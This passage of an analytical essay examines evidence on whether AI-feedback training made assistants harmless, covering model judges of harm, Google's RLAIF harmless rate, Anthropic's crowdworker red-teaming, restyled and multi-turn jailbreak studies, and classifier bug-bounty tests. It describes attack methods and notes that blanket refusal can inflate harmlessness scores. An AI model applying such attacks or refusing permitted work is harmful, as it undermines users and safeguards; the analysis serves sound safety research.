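This probably happened because the AI labels rewarded a pleasant tone, and a comforting sentence can sound pleasant whatever the question was. If such a sentence adds half a point to the preference model's score, the predicted chance that the answer beats an identical one without it is 62 percent, so the assistant gains by adding it everywhere. The April assistants, trained on human feedback, had a similar habit of recommending therapy. The absolute harmfulness score would probably not have revealed either habit, because a comforting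 cliché is not harmful, so people had to read the answers to find them.

### How reliable are model judges of harm?

Scoring harm with models has since become routine. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Of these, 35 used a language model as judge, 39 used a specialised classifier, and only 13 used human annotators. Evidence on how well such judges work is mixed.

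Some of the evidence on model judges is encouraging. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for models that process sound and images, the majority vote of five language models matched that of three human annotators on 92.2 percent of 500 responses. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82, compared with 0.84 among the annotators. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 between model judges and people on whether a final response was unsafe. That was at least as high as the agreement between people, though the sample had only 80 examples.

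Percent agreement can overstate how well a model's judgments match those of humans. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on 100 counselling dialogues with those of human annotators. The two agreed on 78 to 87 percent of the dialogues, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Such a gap can arise when most of the dialogues are harmful, because a model that labels almost everything harmful will then usually be right.

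Reliability also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six model judges on the same answers in English and five other languages. Most judges were fairly consistent across languages when rating the safety of answers to requests about violence and similar harms, but much less consistent for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of that advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other judges mostly accepted it. An average over all kinds of harm may therefore combine topics that a model judges well with topics that it judges badly.

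A more specific worry is that judges react to style. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added apologies, citations, extra words or offers of other help to responses and found that these changes affected model judges' assessments of safety. Such features often accompany safe answers, so a judge can learn to treat them as signs of safety. RL-CAI's refusals were wordy and often ended with an offer of support. If Anthropic's scoring model had the same weakness, part of RL-CAI's improvement on the absolute score could come from style after all. HH RLHF's improvement would be harder to explain this way, because its refusals were often a single short sentence.

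Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having eight automated evaluators rate the same responses from two Llama models under attack. For one of the attacks, a researcher had also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand. Kappa between the evaluators and these labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, and was highest for a judge whose prompt specified what counted as harm. By the human labels, the attack succeeded about equally often on both models. But one classifier rated the older model as more vulnerable, while another rated the newer model as more vulnerable, partly because that classifier flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. All eight evaluators rated a second, much stronger attack as succeeding far more often.

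Large differences between assistants therefore tend to remain when the judge changes, but small ones may not. Anthropic's scoring model differed in being fitted directly to human ratings, but the same caution seems sensible. The opposite trends of helpful RLHF and HH RLHF are probably real. A small gap between HH RLHF and RL-CAI on the same 64 prompts would mean little without human ratings of at least a few hundred of those responses, and the December paper reports none.

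## What does Google's 88 percent harmless rate show?

Google's experiment included human ratings of single responses, which Anthropic's December paper lacked. Lee and colleagues asked raters to judge each response as harmless or harmful, and the harmless rate is the share they judged harmless. It was 88 percent for the assistant trained with AI labels, 76 percent for the one trained with human labels, and 64 percent for the model that both started from.

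Google's 88 percent harmless rate is the clearest early evidence that AI labels can work better than human labels for reducing harm. It is easy to read too much into this result, though, because an assistant can reach a high harmless rate by refusing to answer.

### How Google ran the comparison

The assistants were small models from Google's PaLM 2 family, called PaLM 2 XS. The AI labels came from PaLM 2 L, a much larger model trained to follow instructions but without reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues took their conversations from harmless-base, the part of Anthropic's April data in which crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies from an early assistant.

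PaLM 2 L read each conversation with its two replies and picked the more harmful one. The prompt included two solved examples. In one, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the correct pick is the reply that explains how to falsify a company's accounts rather than the one that dodges the question. Language models tend to favour whichever option comes first or last, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. In a test for this bias on text summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position in both orders for 18 percent of pairs, and PaLM 2 XS did so for 56 percent.

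Human judgment still had some influence on the AI labels. Google tried ten prompts for the harm task and used the one whose labels most often matched those of Anthropic's crowdworkers. That prompt included examples, and its labels matched 72.1 percent of the time on a sample of the training data, compared with 69.4 percent without the examples. Longer instructions, like those human raters usually get, made little difference. If the 28 percent disagreement rate holds for the whole dataset of about 42,000 comparisons, the two sets of labels conflict on nearly 12,000 of them.

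Google trained an XS reward model and an XS assistant on each set of labels. Both assistants and the supervised baseline (the instruction-following XS model before reinforcement learning) then responded to conversations from a held-out test set. Three people rated each response.

### Why Google dropped win rates

For its other two tasks, summarisation and helpful dialogue, Google had raters rank the responses from best to worst without ties, then computed how often one assistant's response ranked above another's. Lee and colleagues did not use this method for harmlessness because many responses were equally safe, which made them difficult to rank.

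The harmless rates themselves show how serious this problem would have been. Suppose that whether one assistant's response is harmless does not depend on whether the other's is. Then the shares of pairs are:

- both harmless: 0.88 × 0.76 = 67 percent
- only the RLAIF response harmless: 0.88 × 0.24 = 21 percent
- only the RLHF response harmless: 0.12 × 0.76 = 9 percent
- both harmful: 0.12 × 0.24 = 3 percent

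A rater who had to choose could decide on harm alone in only about 30 percent of pairs. If raters chose at random in the rest, RLAIF would win 56 percent of the time. In practice, raters choosing between two safe answers pick the friendlier or more detailed one, and a modest shared preference of that kind could easily outweigh the difference in harm. The 30 percent figure also assumes that the two assistants give harmful answers independently. A request that draws a harmful answer from one probably tends to draw one from the other, which would leave even fewer pairs to decide on harm.

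Anthropic's crowdworkers talked with two assistants at once and, at every turn, picked the reply they preferred, under instructions to favour an explained refusal over an evasive one. Under Google's method a curt refusal and a considerate one should both count as harmless, so more considerate refusals would do little to raise the RLAIF assistant's harmless rate. Google also matched its two assistants' training more closely than Anthropic did, and neither went through an equivalent of Anthropic's self-revision stage.

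Anthropic's evaluation was better in other ways. It tested the same assistants for helpfulness, and testers could react to what the assistants wrote.

### How firm the numbers are

| Assistant | Harmless rate | Adjusted for length | Harmful responses per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 64% | 64% | 36 |
| RLHF | 76% | 78% | 24 |
| RLAIF | 88% | 91% | 12 |

Training with human labels cut the baseline's harmful responses by a third, and training with AI labels cut them by two thirds. Lee and colleagues report that RLAIF's advantage over both other models is statistically significant in two-sided paired t-tests, which compare the models' ratings on the same conversations.

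The paper does not state how many responses these percentages are based on. Google's raters gave about 18,000 ratings across all tasks, covering about 2,000 items that each contained one conversation and several responses. The held-out test set for harm was a third of roughly 2,000 conversations, so the harmless rate could be based on at most about 700 conversations.

Treating the two assistants' responses as independent samples gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. For n conversations, the standard error of the difference is

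√((0.76 × 0.24 + 0.88 × 0.12) / n)

With 700 conversations, the 95 percent interval for the 12-point gap runs from about 8 to 16 points. With 200, it runs from about 5 to 19. A gap this large would be significant with as few as 80 conversations, so the significance test supports the direction of the result but gives little information about its size. Lee and colleagues also report how well their raters agreed, but they use a statistic for rankings, which doesn't apply to a choice between harmless and harmful.

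Human raters often prefer longer answers, so Google corrected for length. It fitted a logistic regression that predicts the rating from the length of the response, then computed each assistant's harmless rate at the baseline's average length. The gap between RLHF and RLAIF grew from 12 points to 13, so length probably doesn't explain RLAIF's advantage, though the researchers caution that the correction's accuracy depends on the regression's.

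Correcting for length may also remove some of the behaviour that the harmless rate is supposed to measure. Refusals are often short and answers that comply with harmful requests are often long, so length partly indicates whether the assistant refused.

### Why did the less accurate reward model produce the more harmless assistant?

Google also checked how often each reward model gave the higher score to the reply that crowdworkers had marked as less harmful, using comparisons held out from training. The reward model trained on human labels did so 72.1 percent of the time (coincidentally the same figure as the labeller's agreement), and the one trained on AI labels did so 69.7 percent of the time. People still rated the assistant trained with the second reward model as more harmless.

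The difference may be partly chance, since it is only 2.4 points on at most about 2,000 comparisons. But even a tie would be puzzling given the 12-point gap in the harmless rate.

**Noisy human labels.** The obvious suspicion is that the crowdworkers' labels contain many errors. After all, Bai and colleagues had agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of a mixed sample. But random errors can't produce this pattern by themselves. Let a be the share of pairs in which a reward model picks the truly less harmful reply, and e the share of held-out labels that are wrong at random. Then

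measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the measured 72.1 and 69.7 percent correspond to true accuracies of about 94 and 89 percent. The noise shrinks the gap between the reward models, but the one trained on human labels is still ahead. The order could reverse only if the crowdworkers' errors follow a pattern that appears in both the training labels and the held-out ones. A reward model trained on human labels would then learn that pattern and score higher on the accuracy test because of it, while teaching the assistant the same errors. This explanation is a conjecture, but it is consistent with the numbers.

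The way the crowdworkers collected the data suggests what such a pattern might be. They were trying to provoke the assistant, and they had to pick the worse reply and continue the conversation from it. They may sometimes have picked the reply that left the best opening for their next attack instead of the more harmful one. This is also conjecture. Having to pick the worse reply can't be the whole explanation, because Google gave PaLM 2 L the same task. The difference would have to come from the crowdworkers' stake in how the conversation continued.

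Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels can be seen as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. PaLM 2 L's harm labels may have been more consistent than labels from dozens of crowdworkers, and consistent labels are easier for a small reward model to learn from.

The evidence for this comes from another task, summarization, where PaLM 2 L's labels matched human choices 78.0 percent of the time and those from XS only 62.7 percent. When Google used XS as the labeller, people still preferred the resulting assistant to the baseline 68 percent of the time, so a small labeller can produce some improvement, at least on summaries. The assistant trained with labels from PaLM 2 L was preferred 71 percent of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Lee and colleagues did not run the same test on harm.

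Work on general instruction-following gives a stronger reason to think the labeller's size matters. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) studied training pipelines in which a small model first imitates GPT-3.5's answers and then learns from GPT-4's choices between responses. The second step helped a good deal, but models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the apparent benefit of AI feedback came almost entirely from using a stronger model in the second step.

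*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), an overview of training methods, covers both this critique and Google's harmlessness result. The critique applies to harm only by analogy, since Sharma and colleagues did not test harmlessness or compare AI labels with human ones. Still, it suggests a control for Google's experiment: train XS to imitate PaLM 2 L's own responses to the red-teaming conversations. If that also gave a harmless rate near 88 percent, the result would be due more to the larger model than to its choices between replies.

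Reinforcement learning produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and researchers have to pick one. For each assistant, Google took four checkpoints with high rewards, had an off-the-shelf language model compare their responses with the baseline's, and read through a dozen examples. This could have favoured RLAIF if that model rated responses similarly to the labeller. But Google chose the RLHF checkpoint the same way, and people gave the final ratings, so any effect was probably small, though it can't be calculated from the published numbers.

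Another, more ordinary explanation may account for much of the puzzle. The held-out comparisons contain replies from Anthropic's early assistant, whereas reinforcement learning depends on how a reward model scores the replies of XS. A reward model could do slightly worse on the early assistant's replies and better on those of XS. Google saw a similar reversal on summaries when it trained two reward models on labels from different prompts. One predicted human choices 77.9 percent of the time and the other 74.2 percent, but people preferred the summaries of the assistant trained with the less accurate one 59 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy may be a poor guide to its usefulness, and that researchers should judge it by the assistant it produces.

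### Could human labels have done better?

A later Google paper suggests that human labels could achieve a harmless rate above 76 percent. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) also trained PaLM 2 XS with human labels from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The harmless rate rose from 70.3 percent for their supervised baseline to 96.1 percent.

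These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because PaLM 2 L did the rating, and it agreed with human labels about 91 percent of the time on only 50 samples. But the improvement is much larger than in the earlier experiment. Harmful responses fell by almost nine tenths, compared with a third for the RLHF assistant of Lee and colleagues. The reward models were also more accurate. The XS version predicted 77.0 percent of held-out human choices, compared with 72.1 percent for the earlier one.

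The earlier RLHF assistant may have had a weak reward model or too little tuning, which may explain part of RLAIF's 12-point lead. Without human ratings of both sets of responses, this remains only a possibility. The 88 percent result is therefore better evidence that AI labels work than that human labels are inferior.

### What the harmless rate leaves out

An assistant that refused every request would score close to 100 percent harmless. Partial refusal could also reproduce Google's results. The baseline gave harmful responses in 36 percent of conversations. If it had refused a random third of all conversations, that rate would have fallen to 24 percent, which is the RLHF result. Refusing two thirds would have lowered it to 12 percent, which is the RLAIF result. Google's assistants probably behaved more sensibly than this, but the harmless rate alone can't rule out random refusal.

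Google also measured helpfulness and found RLAIF and RLHF about equal, but that test used different prompts and separately trained assistants. The assistant with the 88 percent harmless rate was trained on harmlessness labels alone, and its reward gave no credit for being useful. In Anthropic's April tests, preference models trained on such labels alone had favoured the less helpful reply. Google's procedure did little to discourage blanket refusal beyond penalising drift from the starting model and having researchers look at a dozen responses per assistant. Adding harmless questions that sound dangerous would have been useful.

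Results from Sidahmed and colleagues show that a model needs little skill to reach a high harmless rate. Their smallest model, PaLM 2 XXS, reached 96.6 percent, the same as the larger PaLM 2 S. In a separate helpfulness test, again with separately trained assistants, the judge preferred XXS's answers to a baseline's about 6 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for PaLM 2 S.

The harmless rate also doesn't measure how severe the harm is. Anthropic's red-teamers rated their success from 0 to 4, but Google's raters could only mark a response as harmful or harmless. Suppose the RLHF assistant's 24 harmful responses per hundred were rude remarks, and the RLAIF assistant's 12 were usable instructions for crimes. The RLAIF assistant would still get the better score, although most people would rather release the RLHF assistant.

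Finally, the conversations were fixed. Crowdworkers had written them while trying to get harmful replies from Anthropic's early assistant. Each Google assistant added a single reply, and nobody read it and tried again with a better excuse. The test was still harder than a list of opening questions, because the workers had kept choosing the more harmful reply. In some conversations, a Google assistant might therefore have to refuse after an earlier turn had agreed to help.

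### When two measures disagree

An experiment at the Chinese technology company Tencent shows how much a result about AI feedback can depend on the measure. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, trained a 13-billion-parameter assistant with preference labels from ChatGPT. About 20 annotators compared its responses to 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories with those of the model it started from, without knowing which model had written which response. They also marked each response as satisfactory or not. A satisfactory response had to be honest, harmless and helpful.

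The trained assistant had a win rate of 58.13 percent, but its satisfaction rate fell from 62.92 to 58.33 percent. Li and colleagues found that it mostly won by improving the style of answers that were already satisfactory. When a prompt asked for the cost of a $25 haircut with a 15 percent tip, both models correctly answered $28.75, and the trained one won because it also showed the calculation. Extra detail introduced errors in other answers. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, for example, the trained assistant added a long commentary that misdescribed the poem.

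The labels help explain this. ChatGPT's choices matched human ones 78 percent of the time on open questions but only 48 percent on multiple-choice questions, so it often rewarded a well-presented wrong answer. Li and colleagues then tried a hybrid method. On maths and multiple-choice questions, it ranked responses with a correct final answer above the rest, then compared the correct ones by how sound their reasoning was. It also added training on harmful prompts. The hybrid method's win rate was slightly lower than that of basic AI feedback, at 56.87 percent, but its satisfaction rate was higher, at 65 percent.

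The fall of 4.58 points amounts to 11 prompts out of 240, which could be chance. But satisfaction kept falling with further training, to 54.58 percent, and the assistant's average score on four standard tests of knowledge, maths and coding also dropped sharply, so the decline is more likely to be real. The decline was in helpfulness, and the experiment gives no reason to think that AI feedback made the assistant more harmful. On the 20 safety prompts, satisfaction rose from 90 to 95 percent, a difference of one response, and the trained assistant won more comparisons than it lost.

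For both Google's harmless rate and Tencent's satisfaction rate, people judged responses one at a time, which makes style less likely to decide the outcome. But to count as satisfactory in Tencent's rate, a response also had to help the user, and Lee and colleagues did not apply that standard to the assistant that scored 88 percent.

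## What do the results say about resistance to deliberate attack?

Anthropic's live comparisons were the only early test in which people could attack an assistant trained with AI feedback and adapt to its answers. Crowdworkers wrote their own messages, read the replies and tried again. Google's assistants each added one reply to a conversation someone else had already written. For its absolute harmfulness score, Anthropic used 64 prompts it had chosen in advance.

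Even the live comparisons were a fairly mild form of attack. Bai and colleagues collected 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 saved versions of their models, so each version gave about 680 answers on average. The harmlessness Elo was based only on which of two assistants' answers the workers preferred. Nobody recorded how often an assistant gave in, and when both did, one of them still won the comparison. The format may also have protected the assistants, because if each conversation continued from the preferred answer, workers dropped the kind of answer that a real attacker would have built on.

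### How Anthropic's earlier assistants held up

The red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues covers human attacks much more fully, but it tested earlier assistants. They finished collecting data in June 2022, six months before the Constitutional AI paper, so the study includes an early model related to HH RLHF but none trained with AI feedback.

In the study, 324 workers attacked four kinds of assistant, each at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The researchers assigned workers to assistants at random and didn't tell them which one they were attacking. The plain model received one example dialogue before each conversation, and the prompted model received 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The rejection-sampling model generated 16 answers to each message and showed the worker the two that a preference model scored as least harmful. The RLHF model was trained to score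 well on the same preference model.

The workers rated about 35 percent of the 38,961 attacks as successful. This figure is a poor measure of how well the better-defended assistants resisted attack, because nearly half of the attacks (17,739) were on the largest prompted model, whose answers Anthropic needed as training data. Only 3,081 were on the largest RLHF model.

The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack, according to the workers' ratings. They also got better scores from the preference model than the plain and prompted models did, though the preference model had selected their answers. The RLHF models' preference model scores improved with size, but their worker ratings did not.

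Ganguli and colleagues thought the rejection-sampling models tended to be harmless by being evasive. The workers therefore gave better ratings to behaviour that Anthropic later tried to train out. RL-CAI was almost never evasive and usually discussed the request while declining it. This may have given attackers more to exploit, but nobody measured this.

The 14 examples of good behaviour made no discernible difference against live attackers, which contradicted the company's earlier tests. In those tests, which used a fixed set of prompts, the examples had made models less toxic, especially the largest ones. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than a person in conversation. The same could be true of the prompts behind the absolute harmfulness score and Google's harmless rate.

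### What the red team could have missed

Workers judged whether an attack had succeeded, but they could not always tell. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their workers had the expertise to judge answers about weapons or drugs. Many people would count the made-up wifi app as a successful attack, although it would not help a thief. Some of the home addresses that assistants gave in response to attacks seeking personal information were also invented. Workers could also have mistaken an accurate, dangerous technical answer for a harmless one.

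Agreement was limited even among the three reviewers of each transcript, who had not carried out the attack. Their kappa was at most 0.55.

Pay probably affected the attacks too. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused one template, changing one word each time. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python programs. When the researchers, who knew the system, tested the RLHF model informally, they also found a class of successful role-play attacks that was missing from the thousands of paid attempts in the released data.

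Some workers were also much better than others at attacking the assistants. Ganguli and colleagues used a statistical model to account for each worker's skill, and their main comparisons between assistants still held. However, the most effective workers' results matter more than the average for judging resistance to a determined attacker.

### Why a low average does not limit the worst case

Rejection sampling and RLHF both improved the average harmlessness score, but Ganguli and colleagues still found many harmful conversations among the lowest scores. How much these conversations matter depends on how an attacker can elicit them.

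Suppose an assistant answers 2 percent of red-team messages harmfully. If each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. But the same average could come from an assistant that always fails on 2 percent of topics and never fails on the rest. In that case, repeating a request doesn't help, and the attacker has to try different topics.

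More generally, let p be the chance of a harmful answer on one attempt at a given topic. The chance of at least one harmful answer in n attempts on a randomly chosen topic is

1 − average over topics of (1 − p)ⁿ

At n = 1, this is the average failure rate. For larger n, it also depends on how p varies between topics. The table compares three assistants with the same 2 percent average.

| How the failures are spread | One attempt | 100 attempts on one random topic | One attempt on each of 100 random topics |
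|---|---|---|---|
| Every topic fails 2% of the time | 2% | 87% | 87% |
| A tenth of topics fail 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 10% | 87% |
| 2% of topics always fail, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 87% |

The middle column matters to an attacker who wants one particular thing, such as a way into the neighbour's wifi, while the last column matters to one who will accept any harmful answer, perhaps to embarrass the developer. A harmlessness average doesn't show these differences between the three assistants.

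The red-teaming data suggest that some kinds of attack succeeded more often than others. Requests for advice on committing violence seemed to work more often than attempts to draw out offensive language. Among the five most common kinds of attack, those involving non-violent wrongdoing, such as lying and cheating, had a relatively high success rate. Ganguli and colleagues thought these attacks might be subtler than the others.

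These calculations assume that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. If the chance of success starts at 2 percent and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the attacker has a 49 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, compared with 18 percent without learning. A more skilled attacker may also start with a higher chance, and one with a larger budget can make more attempts.

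Even a perfect record would provide limited evidence of resistance to attack. If all 3,081 attacks on the largest RLHF model had failed, the true success rate for those workers could have been as high as about 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, there would be a 62 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 further attempts by the same workers would succeed. The bound would not apply to people who attack differently.

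### What Anthropic said about robustness

Bai and colleagues did not claim to have made their assistants robust. Near the end of the December paper, they call robustness "another remaining issue" and ask whether models can become "essentially immune to red-team attacks". Robustness was a major motivation for their research, but they expected Constitutional AI to help mainly by making later work easier.

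Developers can make an assistant more robust by having models generate many attacks and training the assistant against the ones that work. The researchers argued that doing this intensively with the older kind of harmlessness training would make the assistant so evasive that it simply refused to help. If an assistant could become more harmless without becoming much less useful, developers could continue the training for longer. AI feedback could also label the assistant's newest answers automatically, which would keep the preference model up to date as the assistant's behaviour changed. The researchers left both the attack training and the automatic labelling to future work. They also hoped that chain-of-thought reasoning would eventually let models think through the hidden risks of a request.

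Bai and colleagues also warned that reducing the need for human feedback could make it easier for developers to deploy systems that people had not thoroughly tested or observed. Those systems might fail in unforeseen ways. But fewer people would have to do the unpleasant work of provoking harmful answers.

Later accounts made broader claims about the results. Anthropic (2023) used a graph of the assistants' Elo scores in an April policy memo to present Constitutional AI as a win-win improvement on standard RLHF, and described the resulting models as less likely to help with unsafe or unethical requests. Elo scores do not measure how often a model helps with such requests, though the falling absolute harmfulness score gives the claim some support. Anthropic also wrote in *Claude's Constitution*, a public explanation of the method, that its model had "responded more appropriately to adversarial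 inputs". This is fair if "adversarial inputs" means messages from crowdworkers who were trying to provoke harm, but readers could easily take it to cover any attack. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs*, presented an advantage over another assistant as protection.

Outsiders would have needed the original models to test the stronger reading. Anthropic published the principles, the prompts used to apply them, sample responses and the evaluation questions, but Bai and colleagues do not mention releasing the 52-billion-parameter assistants. It is unclear whether anyone outside the company ever attacked those models.

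Attacks on Anthropic's public Claude models show how well those later models resist attack, but they can't show how RL-CAI would have fared or whether it would have resisted attack better than HH RLHF. Anthropic has trained Claude models with Constitutional AI since 2023, but in *Claude's new constitution*, the company wrote that its approach had "evolved significantly" since then. The pretrained models and much of the other training are also different.

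### Restyled requests

Recent evaluations have more directly measured the gap between refusing a plain request and resisting an attack. For *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests from an established safety test in five literary or scholarly styles, keeping the harmful aim. They sent the rewritten requests to 31 models from a range of companies. Each request was a single message, so the attacker could not react to a refusal. Three other models judged the answers by majority vote, and people reviewed uncertain cases.

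The plain requests drew unsafe answers 3.84 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for the rewritten ones, which ranged from 37 to 65 percent across the five styles. The attacker needed only one attempt and no knowledge of the target model. A model that recognises dangerous requests mainly by familiar wording would behave this way, and Galisai and colleagues conclude that current safety training generalises poorly.

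The benchmark probably measures how often models respond better than it measures how much danger results. The judges counted an answer as unsafe if it gave advice or workarounds for a harmful request, even if the advice would not have worked. The success rate was highest, at 69 percent, for specialised advice about elections, where an unsafe answer may be much less serious than one about weapons. Still, judging errors could explain a rise from 4 to 55 percent only if they were very large and much more common for rewritten requests.

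Rewritten requests succeeded less often against Anthropic's models than against any other company's, but they still succeeded 16.73 percent of the time, or about one time in six. That is about 14 points above the rate for plain requests. The result is consistent with Anthropic's training methods helping, but it is weak evidence for Constitutional AI in particular, because companies differ in their models, data and safeguards as well as in their source of feedback.

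### Refusals that nearly failed

Two models may refuse the same request even though one of them came much closer to answering it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimated how much of that probability leads to harm:

H(x) = sum of P(y | x) over all harmful continuations y of prompt x

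Because there are far too many continuations to check, the researchers kept no more than the two most likely tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step, for a few steps, and had another model judge whether the resulting openings were harmful. H is the share of probability on openings judged harmful. It is only a rough guide to what the full answers would contain, but it predicted fairly well which prompts produced harmful answers when the researchers sampled answers separately.

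They tested four small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 100 harmful requests. When each model always chose its likeliest next token, none produced a harmful answer to a plain request, which is a perfect score on the usual measure. But H, the probability that a randomly sampled answer opens harmfully, averaged 0.211 for a Mistral model, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for a Llama model. If a particular request had an H of 0.211, ten random samples would include at least one harmful opening with probability 91 percent. At 0.002, the probability would be about 2 percent.

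To bring in the attacker's budget, Kapoor and colleagues took the highest H among all the prompts tried so far:

susceptibility after q attempts = the largest of H(x₀), H(x₁), …, H(x_q)

Here x₀ is the original request and the others are the attacker's rewordings. After 18 rewordings from a fixed list, average susceptibility rose to about 0.91 for the Qwen models, 0.78 for Mistral and 0.14 for Llama. Mistral had been by far the most susceptible to plain requests, but the Qwen models were more susceptible after rewording. The early data can't rule out that RL-CAI's advantage over HH RLHF in crowdworker conversations would likewise have shrunk or reversed under stronger attack.

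The researchers also sampled 100 answers to each of the 18 rewordings for 30 of the requests, or 1,800 answers per request. Three of the models gave at least one harmful answer to every request, and Llama did so for 77 percent of them. An automated attacker could make 1,800 attempts per request, though that is a lot.

In another experiment, a second model rewrote each request based on the target's earlier answers, using at most 12 queries. One version of this search kept the attempts that a judge rated most harmful and succeeded in 33 to 66 percent of runs, depending on the target. Another version kept the attempts with the highest H. Counting a success by either version raised the range to 52 to 82 percent. Each version found weaknesses that the other missed, so a model that resists one adaptive attack may still be vulnerable to another.

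### Longer conversations

Most of the crowdworkers' red-teaming conversations lasted one to four turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested how well models resist longer attacks. They used open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta and Google and two harmful requests, one about medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a persistent user, and a safety classifier labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

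| Answer in the conversation | Share of answers labelled safe |
|---|---|
| First | 85–100% |
| Sixth | 38–61% |
| Fifty-first | 15–44% |

The ranges cover all six combinations of model and request. Safety started to fall at about the second answer and then declined more gradually. Conversations as short as the crowdworkers' would have shown the start of the decline but not most of it.

The classifier rated the simulated user's messages safer as the conversations went on, while the assistant's answers became less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions remain in the conversation and make further compliance more likely. The classifier may also have missed harmful aims that the user pursued indirectly. Because the conversations continued after the first unsafe answer, the later rates partly reflect assistants that had already answered unsafely. A real attacker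 might have stopped by then.

Salmani and Lewis call the results a proof of concept, which seems right. The experiment used only two requests and one classifier, with no human ratings, so it can't establish a typical rate of decline. It does show that a model can answer almost perfectly at first and much worse by the sixth answer.

### Why the attack rates can't be compared

The success rates of these attacks aren't comparable with each other or with the 35 percent that Anthropic's crowdworkers reported, because the studies used different models, requests, budgets and definitions of success.

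Changing only the definition of a successful attack can greatly change the measured success rate. When Wan and colleagues applied eight automated evaluators to the same answers, the success rate of one attack ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, depending on the evaluator and the model. Changing the cutoff on one evaluator's five-point scale lowered its overall rate from 4.6 to 1.3 percent.

The evaluators disagreed most often about successful attacks. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, almost all of which were failed attacks. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator had labelled as successful attacks. An evaluator can therefore be right about nearly every answer and still miss many of the rare successful attacks, which matter most when assessing the worst case.

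Wan and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to two different questions: whether the model did what the attacker asked, and whether its answer could cause harm. The answer recommending a made-up wifi app did what the attacker asked but could not cause harm. Anthropic's crowdworkers were free to judge answers by either question.

Comparisons within each study are more reliable because the same judges assessed the plain and attacked versions. In all three recent experiments, models that usually or always refused at first became much less safe under a stronger attack. The early Constitutional AI and RLAIF papers contain no such comparison, so it is unknown how much a stronger attack would reduce the safety of RL-CAI and HH RLHF.

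### Classifiers around the assistant

Anthropic has since added a defence outside the assistant. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that check what users send to the assistant and what it sends back. These classifiers were developed from a written constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method keeps Constitutional AI's idea of training from written rules, but applies it to the classifiers instead of the assistant.

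The researchers then paid outsiders to attack the system through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people for finding security flaws. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get past the safeguards and draw detailed answers to all ten target questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417) and report that the classifiers resisted the attacks well.

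Ganguli and colleagues' workers could complete at least ten conversations an hour, so their 38,961 attacks would have taken at most about 3,900 hours. Those hours were spread across 12 assistants and any topics the workers chose. The later programme probably spent more time on just one system and ten questions, which makes it a far more demanding test of that system.

The test was also narrower. A strategy that worked on only three of the ten questions would not have counted as universal, even if those three answers were dangerous. The questions did not cover the insults, fraud and burglary that made up much of the earlier red teaming.

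The programme's scoring came closer to measuring actual harm than crowdworkers' preferences did. A model graded each answer by how much of a checklist of harmful information it contained. The follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), used eight questions and counted an answer as a successful attack if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. A vague or invented answer would therefore tend to fail, even if the assistant had not refused.

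Anthropic's use of classifiers suggests that it did not consider the assistant's own training sufficient for the most dangerous subjects. A second defence can be worth having even when the first is good, so this doesn't show that the training had failed. If 2 percent of attempts draw a harmful answer from the assistant and the classifiers independently miss 5 percent of those answers, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. The classifiers then reduce the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts from 87 percent to about 10 percent. The real benefit is probably smaller, because an adaptive attacker will look for inputs that defeat both defences.

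Classifiers make attacks on Claude an even less direct test of Constitutional AI. When an attack on a classifier-protected Claude model fails, the model may have refused or a classifier may have blocked the exchange, and only a refusal by the model would be evidence about its training.

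## What do the results say about how deeply refusals were embedded?

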